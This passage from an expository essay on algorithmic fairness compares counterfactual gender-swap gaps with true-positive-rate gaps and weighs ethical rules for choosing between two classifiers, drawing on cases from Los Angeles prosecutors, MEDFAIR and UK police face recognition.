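Counterfactual tests swap the gendered words within each biography, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, which avoids comparing different people. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) compared these tests with ordinary TPR gaps on Bias in Bios in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*. For each occupation, they calculated the usual gap between women and men, and a swap gap, which is the TPR when every biography is worded as a woman's minus the TPR when every biography is worded as a man's.

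The swap gap was closer to zero than the ordinary gap in nearly every occupation, and sometimes the two had opposite signs. These are three of the seven occupations where that happened with a bag-of-words classifier, in percentage points:

| Occupation | Ordinary gap | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 | +0.8 |
| Physician | +10.5 | −0.5 |
| Pastor | +1.3 | −8.8 |

The classifier was slightly better at finding female pastors than male ones, but it was less likely to label the same pastor's biography correctly when the biography was worded as a woman's. Other differences between the women's and men's biographies must have offset this. An analyst who looked only at TPRs would have missed the clearest evidence of unequal treatment in the table.

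The reverse mistake is just as easy. When Chen and colleagues set the classifier's weights for gender words to zero, every swap gap became zero by construction, but most occupations still had an ordinary gap. Their training experiments with BERT, a language model, show the same thing. One method adds a gender-swapped copy of each training biography. Another reweights the training examples according to how common each combination of gender and occupation is. The gaps below are root-mean-square values across occupations, averaged over three runs:

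| Training | Accuracy | Ordinary gap (points) | Swap gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.64% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Swapped copies | 95.65% | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Reweighting | 95.51% | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Both | 95.78% | 4.6 | 0.1 |

Swapped copies almost eliminated the swap gap, but they reduced the ordinary gap by no more than the typical variation between runs. Reweighting reduced both gaps, in this case with almost no loss of accuracy.

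A swap gap is direct evidence that gender words affect predictions, which a difference between groups can't provide. But a small swap gap doesn't show that a classifier ignores gender, because the swap changes only a short list of pronouns and titles and leaves first names, *husband* and *women's college* unchanged. The swap can also produce odd sentences, and it doesn't create the biography that a man with the same career would have had.

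### What this means for comparing two classifiers

Comparing A with B among the 100 female surgeons avoids much of this difficulty. Both classifiers use the same biographies, so B's 10-point lead can't come from a difference between women's and men's biographies. If the lead isn't due to chance, B finds more female surgeons than A does at its current operating point.

It is riskier to conclude that B is fairer because women gained more than men. In the example with calibrated scores, lowering the threshold from 50% to 35% would raise women's TPR from 63% to 95% and leave men's at 90%. Only women gain, because only women have scores between the two thresholds, and the program gives each biography the same score as before. This is another reason to match false positive rates before comparing models.

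A second classifier can also show that the first one is partly responsible for its TPR gap, which an adjusted TPR can't establish. Suppose the second classifier finds 80 of the 100 female surgeons in that example with no more false positives than the first. The women's biographies then contained useful information that the first classifier failed to use.

Wrong labels can still reverse a comparison within one group. Suppose 15 of the 100 women labelled surgeons are really surgical nurses, and B classifies all 15 as surgeons while A classifies only three that way. Among the 85 real surgeons, A finds 57 and B finds 55, so A is slightly ahead even though B led on the original labels. Checking the labels of the 26 women on whom A and B disagree would reveal this, and is much less work than checking all 100.

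Unrepresentative data can do the same. Suppose 70 of the 100 women have long biographies, and A finds 42 of them and B finds 56. The other 30 have short biographies, and A finds 18 of them and B finds 14. If 70% of the employer's applicants have short biographies instead, A will find 60% of the female surgeons and B about 57%. An analyst who knows the applicants' mix can reweight the results to match it, if length is the only difference that matters.

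### The case for equal rates whatever the cause

Defenders of equal opportunity can accept the statistical argument and still want the gap closed, because their concern is for the people the classifier misses, whatever the cause of the gap. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, which examines a calculator for urinary tract infections in children, holds that a child with an infection should have the same chance of being identified as high-risk regardless of race. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues for equal TPRs in its clinical task because a missed case can be life-threatening.

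In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record based 6 month mortality risk model*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues found that a model was less likely to identify some marginalised patients who might benefit from palliative care. They suggested the patients' younger age as a possible reason. Age might explain the gap even if the model's estimates were sound, but the patients the model missed would still go without a consultation. Similarly, in hiring, a lower TPR reduces a group's share of the candidates, whatever the cause.

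The statistical argument also rests on the moral assumption that predicting as accurately as possible for every group serves fairness. Pfohl and colleagues make this assumption but say nobody should take it for granted. Groups' data often differ because of past disadvantage, such as unequal exposure to the causes of poor health. An ideal predictor can accurately predict the results of that disadvantage and still add to it.

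*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) allows false positive rates to differ by up to λ times the difference in the groups' base rates (the share of each group that belongs to the class) and flags anything larger. With base rates of 30% and 20% and a λ of 0.5, the limit would be 5 points. In the paper's experiments, intermediate values of λ detected unfair subgroups better than either extreme. But a similar rule for TPRs would allow none of the 27-point gap in the calibrated example, where the base rates are equal and the gap comes entirely from how clear-cut the biographies are.

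The defenders are right that an explanation doesn't make a gap harmless, but the explanation affects which remedy will work. Lowering the threshold for the 80 women with a score of 40% would find 32 more surgeons and wrongly label the other 48 women as surgeons. Asking all 80 for their current job would find the same 32 surgeons without the wrong labels.

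## Deciding which trade-off to accept

Choosing B over A means finding 15 more women and 32 fewer men. More data would make those figures more precise, but whether B is the better choice depends on how much missing a woman matters compared with missing a man.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices. Liang and colleagues name three kinds of designer after them, without taking sides. A utilitarian minimises total errors, a Rawlsian minimises the errors of the worse-off group, and an egalitarian minimises the difference between the groups. Two more rules suit this kind of comparison. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are worse off, and others set a minimum for everyone and then choose the most accurate option that meets it. Applied to the three-profession example, the rules disagree:

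| Rule | What it compares | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | People missed | 270 | 287 | A |
| Rawlsian | Lowest rate in any cell | 60% | 70% | B |
| Egalitarian | Largest gap | 20 points | 12 points | B |
| Egalitarian | Average gap | 6.7 points | 10.7 points | A |
| Prioritarian | Misses, female surgeons counting double | 310 | 317 | A |
| Prioritarian | Misses, female surgeons counting triple | 350 | 347 | B |
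| Minimum first | Is every cell at least 65%? | No | Yes | B |
| Minimum first | Is every cell at least 75%? | No | No | Neither |

### Arguments for and against each rule

The best argument for counting total misses is that it treats every person alike. But the total doesn't show which groups the missed people belong to. If A were changed so that it found 18 more male teachers and 17 fewer female surgeons, it would have one fewer miss in total but would find only 43% of the female surgeons.

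John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that economic and social inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. Applied to the cells, his principle favours B, because female surgeons have the lowest rate under both classifiers and B finds more of them. The economist John Harsanyi objected that such a rule lets a tiny gain for the worst-off outweigh any loss to everyone else. A classifier that found 61% of the people in every cell would beat A by this rule, although it would miss 585 people and A misses 270. Rawls intended the principle for the main institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients.

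The Rawlsian result also depends on how the groups are defined. When the professions are pooled, men are the worse-off gender under both classifiers. Their true positive rate is 81.3% under A and 77.1% under B, so the same rule now favours A.

Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, or at least that people competing for the same jobs should have the same chance of being noticed. They have to answer the levelling-down objection, which is that a gap can shrink because the better-off group does worse, without anyone else doing better. They also have to say whether they mean the largest gap, which is smaller under B, or the average gap, which is smaller under A.

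Derek Parfit described prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, levelling down is never an improvement, because nobody benefits. The difficulty is deciding how much extra weight to give the worse off. A prioritarian who gives them almost none agrees with the utilitarian, and one who gives them an enormous amount agrees with the Rawlsian. If only female surgeons get extra weight, B is better once finding one of them counts more than 2.7 times as much as finding anyone else. But B finds only 72% of male teachers, barely more than the 70% of female surgeons it finds, so a consistent prioritarian would give those men extra weight too. If male teachers get a weight of 1.5, female surgeons need a weight above 3.7 for B to be better.

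Rawlsians and prioritarians also face the problem that being in a group with a low TPR doesn't make someone badly off. Surgeons usually earn far more than nurses and teachers, so someone who judged how well off people are over their whole lives might give the extra weight to the male nurses and teachers whom B misses.

Setting a minimum reflects Harry Frankfurt's argument that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether they have the same. The choice of minimum can decide the result:

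- If it is 60% or lower, both classifiers qualify and A wins because it misses fewer people.
- If it is above 60% but no higher than 70%, only B qualifies.
- If it is above 70%, neither qualifies.

A minimum true positive rate is very sensitive near the cutoff. B meets a 70% minimum exactly, so it would fail if it found one fewer female surgeon. Above the cutoff, the rule ignores how the misses are spread across subgroups, and someone has to explain why the minimum is 70% and not 69%. A limit on the largest gap between subgroups also depends heavily on where it is set. A 15-point limit leaves only B, and a 10-point limit rules out both classifiers.

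### The break-even weight

Someone who thinks missing a woman is worse than missing a man can ask how much worse it would have to be for B to be the better choice. Let w be the weight of a missed woman when a missed man counts as 1. A misses 130 women and 140 men, while B misses 115 women and 172 men. B is better if

115w + 172 < 130w + 140

which simplifies to 15w > 32. So B is preferable only if missing a woman counts more than about 2.1 times as much as missing a man.

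It's easier to argue about how many extra men a manager would accept missing to find one more woman than about how much fairness matters in general. A manager who would accept missing three should choose B, while one who would accept only two should choose A.

The overall figure combines three professions with very different results. Among surgeons, B is better at any positive weight for women, because it finds ten more women and the same number of men. Among nurses, A is better at any weight, because B finds no more women and 12 fewer men. Among teachers, B finds five more women and 20 fewer men, so the break-even weight is 4. The overall figure also depends on the mix of applicants. With 200 female surgeons instead of 100 and the other cells unchanged, B would find 25 more women overall, and the overall break-even weight would fall to about 1.3.

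The break-even weight is very sensitive to noise. Based on the disagreements between A and B in each cell, the standard error is about 9 people for the women's gain of 15 and 11 for the men's loss of 32. If the gain were one standard error larger and the loss one standard error smaller, the break-even weight would be below 1, and B would be better even with equal weights. If the gain were one standard error smaller and the loss one standard error larger, it would be above 7. So someone whose weight is 2 or 3 can't be confident about either choice, and would learn more from testing more people than from refining the weight.

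### Whether a missed woman should count more

One reason to give women more weight is that they are already a minority among surgeons, and both classifiers reduce their share further. Women are 20% of the surgeons tested, but only 15.8% of those A correctly identifies (60 of 380) and 17.9% of those B correctly identifies (70 of 390).

However, the same argument applies to men in nursing. They are 20% of the nurses tested and 20% of those A correctly finds, but only 17.8% of those B finds (78 of 438). Someone who objects to a classifier shrinking a minority's share should give the same extra weight to female surgeons and male nurses. B finds 10 more female surgeons but 12 fewer male nurses, and 15 fewer teachers overall, so A remains the better choice however large that extra weight is.

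Supporters of B therefore need a reason that applies to women in particular. They could point to women's past exclusion from surgery, or to the fact that surgeons have more pay and influence than nurses. They could also argue that women are more likely to be overlooked elsewhere, so a woman this classifier misses has fewer other chances.

The case against unequal weights is that a male teacher whom B misses loses the same opportunity as a female teacher whom A misses, and he isn't responsible for how other employers have treated women. Group averages are also a crude guide to who has other chances, since some of the women B finds will have several offers and some of the men it misses will have none. If the concern is access to other opportunities, an employer could often address it more directly, for example by letting any applicant correct the label.

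### What a miss costs

A miss can also be more serious in some professions than in others. B is better if missing a surgeon is more than 2.7 times as bad as missing a nurse or teacher. If missing any surgeon counts double, and missing a woman also counts more than missing a man, the weight for women has to be only about 1.3 for B to be better.

The weight given to each group depends on whose interests it represents. An employer might give surgeons more weight because they are hard to recruit, while a town short of teachers might give teachers more. For an applicant, the harm from a miss depends mostly on what happens next. A qualified nurse whom the classifier misses loses a few days if a person then reads the application, but may lose the job and never learn why if the rejection is automatic.

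The harm from a wrong label also depends on how the label is used. A nurse labelled a teacher might get an irrelevant job advertisement, but if an employer uses the labels to filter applications for a nursing job, nobody will see the nurse's application.

Being found isn't always a benefit. When police use a program to look for wanted people, a higher TPR for one group means its wanted members are more likely to face arrest than those of other groups. The rules above would have to count that group as worse off, at least from the wanted people's point of view. A missing child on the same list, however, would benefit from being found.

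### Choosing 150 people in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had to weigh these considerations when it planned to help people who repeatedly face misdemeanour charges. Its staff would prepare a social service plan for a person in advance, and prosecutors could use it instead of ordinary sentencing if that person was charged again. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) described how they built a model to choose which people to prepare plans for.

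Of 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or jail booking, 18,374 had a new one within six months. The researchers assumed that the office could prepare about 150 plans, so even a perfect model would have had a TPR of 0.8%. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 109 had a new case or booking within six months.

A false positive cost staff time but did little harm to the person, because nobody would use the plan unless they returned. A miss meant that someone who might have benefited got no plan. The researchers therefore compared TPRs by race and ethnicity, and found that the model selected too few Hispanic people relative to the number who returned. They gave the office these options, which used a different threshold for each group:

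| Option | Plans | Share of those selected who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, ignoring group | 150 | 72.7% |
| Equal TPRs | 150 | 70.7% |
| Higher TPRs for groups with higher return rates | 150 | 70.7% |
| Equal TPRs, with nobody in the original 150 losing a place | 218 | Not given |
| Higher TPRs for groups with higher return rates, with nobody losing a place | 228 | Not given |

With 150 plans, the two fairer options would have reached 106 people who returned instead of 109, a seemingly small loss. But they would have distributed the plans differently. Equalizing TPRs would have given Black people fewer plans than the original ranking did, while the other option would have kept that number closer to the original.

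The option with higher TPRs for some groups is a real example of deliberately accepting different miss rates across groups. With 228 plans, the targets were 1.04% for Black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for White people. The reasoning was that equal TPRs would help each group in proportion and leave existing differences in return rates unchanged, whereas higher TPRs for the groups that returned most often might narrow them. This works only if the plans help people, which the researchers said the office should keep checking.

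Critics of group-specific thresholds object that two people with the same risk score can get different decisions. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that choosing a fairer but less accurate model has the same effect in a less visible way. Someone who would have qualified under the more accurate model misses out, even though the information needed to recognise their case was available. By the same reasoning, an employer who picks B over A for the sake of female surgeons is still responsible for the men B misses, even though B has a single rule for everyone.

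Some scholars think the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* might prohibit adjusting an algorithm by protected group after seeing its results. Others think the problem in that case was taking away a benefit people had already been awarded, so the ruling wouldn't prevent changes to future decisions.

The researchers discussed the options in detail with officials and treated the final choice as a matter of policy and judgment. They didn't report which option the office adopted.

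### Checking that there is a trade-off

Los Angeles could have equalised the rates with little loss of accuracy, and this may be common in programmes of that kind. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested the same approach in four other settings: mental health outreach in a Kansas county, housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador and crowdfunding for classrooms. Each programme could help only a limited number of people, schools or buildings.

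The thresholds were chosen on past data and tested on later data, as an agency would have to. Before the adjustment, the better-served group's TPR was at least 50% higher than the other group's, and the disparity was much larger among Salvadoran students. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

In Kansas, every candidate model the researchers examined had a significant disparity before the adjustment, so choosing among them wouldn't have been enough to remove it.

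Kher and colleagues similarly found that, on three datasets about bank customers and shopping coupons, separate thresholds equalised the groups' selection rates while lowering accuracy by at most 0.1 points. They left classifiers with separate thresholds out of their comparison because there would have been no trade-off to study.

A better alternative to A and B may be harder to find in occupation classification. A programme with 150 places and thousands of eligible people can usually replace one person with another at nearly the same risk, but when each biography gets one label, finding more surgeons can mean missing nurses and teachers. Separate thresholds also require the employer to use each person's group, which carries legal risk. Even so, an analyst should look for a better alternative before asking anyone to choose between A and B.

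### Applying the Rawlsian rule to medical images

*MEDFAIR* provides the largest test of the Rawlsian rule as a way of choosing models. Its researchers trained more than 7,000 models on ten sets of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. For models with ordinary training, they compared three ways of choosing among the different settings:

1. Pick the model with the best overall AUC.
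2. Discard every model that another one dominates, then pick the one with the highest AUC for its worst-served group.
3. Find the best AUC that any model achieves for each group, and pick the model that comes closest to achieving all of them at once.

The second method, minimax Pareto selection, did significantly better for the worst-served group than choosing by overall AUC, with an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3 against about 2.5. Its overall AUC wasn't significantly worse. By contrast, none of the specialised methods for reducing bias significantly outperformed ordinary training. Changing the selection rule takes almost no extra work once the models exist, so this result is useful to anyone with saved checkpoints.

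But the result may not hold for TPRs because, unlike AUC, they depend on the threshold. Some of the datasets were also small (one had 110 scans), so chance can make a group look worst served.

The researchers suggest using the Rawlsian rule for diagnosis and prioritizing equality between groups when allocating scarce resources such as intensive care beds. In recruitment, a classifier that tells people which jobs might suit them resembles diagnosis, while one that fills ten interview slots resembles allocating beds.

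### Choosing among 16 language models

Kher and colleagues found which of their 16 language models was best at each of 29 weights, ranging from counting only accuracy to counting only the gap. The best model changes only twice, at weights of about 2.8 and 5.1, so a decision-maker doesn't need an exact weight. They only need to know whether they would give up 2.8 points of accuracy to reduce the gap by one point and, if so, whether they would give up 5.1.

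The researchers also developed a way to choose a model while the system is in use, before anyone knows how well each one works. The method keeps a range of plausible values for each model's accuracy and gap. For every new biography, it draws one value at random from each range, calculates each model's score, and uses the model that scores highest. The ranges narrow as results come in. Models with uncertain results get some use because they occasionally draw a high score, but consistently poor ones soon stop being used.

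Across 50,000 biographies, when all the weight was on accuracy, this method averaged half a percentage point below the best model, while using the models in turn averaged 17.8 points below. When all the weight was on fairness, this method averaged 2.1 points from the best gap, while using the models in turn averaged 10.4.

If an employer learns which classifier is better by using A and B on current applicants, the people who apply early are more likely to be judged by a poor model. This method also needs more trials when one group is small, and if the measure were a TPR gap, it would have to wait for the true labels. Testing A and B on past applications, where possible, seems preferable to experimenting on current applicants.

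### Police face recognition in the UK

British police have made several decisions about face recognition after seeing results by group. Essex Police uses cameras to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, who may be wanted for a crime, missing or at risk of harm. It commissioned a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past the cameras. The system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. It was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, and more likely to identify men than women.

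The force stopped using the cameras while it waited for a second study. That study, by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), also found the highest rate among Black men, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force then chose a threshold of 55, where NPL had found no significant difference in true or false positives. The police's chief scientific adviser recommended against a higher threshold because the system would miss more offenders who threatened the public. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have increased identifications by 1.7%, but he doubted that this was worth a 0.23% increase in the proportion of false alarms.

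Essex Police is more reassuring about false positives than the Cambridge results justify. It states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. Yet Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were Black. They also report that the Cambridge researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Six errors are too few to establish a disparity, but they are a reason to keep checking for one.

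A national UK police system that compares suspects' photographs with more than 19 million custody images shows what can happen when users control the threshold. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that it suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the chiefs reversed the change a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads.

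The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm. In NPL's tests, the old algorithm returned the right person in more than 99% of searches where a match existed, and the new one did so in 100%, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Their overall TPRs were therefore nearly equal. The more important difference is that the new algorithm has accurate settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) lists bidders' test performance among the selection criteria, but not performance by group.

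These decisions show that the operating point can matter as much as the choice of model, but none is a clear example of an agency choosing between two models by their subgroup TPRs. Los Angeles and Essex adjusted a single model, and in the national system false positives were the main concern.

### Who may set the weights

An analyst can calculate a break-even weight but has no special authority to decide whether missing a woman should count twice as much as missing a man. In Los Angeles, the officials responsible for the programme took part in that decision. In the national police system, the forces that benefited from more leads got the threshold changed, but people at risk of a false match had no comparable influence.

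Outside oversight depends on someone passing on the results. Police chiefs knew about the bias for over a year before Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Public authorities in Britain have a legal duty to consider equality when they make such decisions, but the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

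Essex Police consulted an independent data ethics committee, which advised the force not to rely on either study alone. Consulting a committee is better than leaving the decision to the system's users, though its experts may have different priorities from the people the cameras scan.

Researchers have tried to learn from the public how much weight to give fairness. Few people could state that weight, so researchers usually ask them to choose between concrete outcomes and infer the weight from their answers. In 2019, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause used a series of such choices to find which definition of fairness best matched each participant's views. Demographic parity was the most frequent match, which gives reason to doubt that the public shares researchers' preference for equal TPRs. However, the participants were online workers judging imaginary cases, and the outcomes did not affect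 them.

The WeBuildAI project in Pittsburgh involved people its results would affect. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations at a food charity compared pairs of possible destinations for donated food. The researchers built a model of each participant's preferences and used the models' predictions as votes on where each delivery should go.

An employer could similarly ask applicants and recruiters whether they would accept missing 32 more men to find 15 more women. The answers may depend on the wording, so it would be worth asking some people the same question with the sexes reversed. Averaging the answers could let a large group outvote a small one, so the employer should report each group's answers separately.

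### A procedure for making the choice

The employer in the three-profession example could proceed as follows:

1. **Describe the consequences.** Write down what happens to people the classifier finds, misses or mislabels, and whether being found is a benefit.
2. **Fix the rule.** Before anyone sees the results by group, choose the decision rule, any minimum rates, a limit on false positives and a range of acceptable weights. Record who approved them and why.
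3. **Look for alternatives.** Discard any classifier that another one dominates, and check whether a different threshold or a third model would avoid the trade-off.
4. **Vary the weights.** Apply the rule across the whole range and report where the choice changes. If the range is 1 to 1.5, A is better throughout on the measured rates. If it is 1 to 3, the choice changes at about 2.1, and the employer has to defend a narrower range or admit that its principles don't settle the matter.
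5. **Record who loses.** If the employer chooses B, the record should state that it found 12 fewer male nurses and 20 fewer male teachers than A in the test. If it chooses A, the record should state that it found ten fewer female surgeons and five fewer female teachers.
6. **Consider using neither.** Compare both classifiers with the current process, including the people that process misses.

If the employer set a 75% minimum in advance, both classifiers fail, and lowering the minimum to 70% after seeing the results would amount to choosing B and then writing a rule to justify it. Rejecting both needs its own evidence, because the recruiters who would read the biographies instead might find only half of the female surgeons. The employer should have the recruiters label a sample of the same biographies, without seeing the answers, and calculate their rates in the same six cells.
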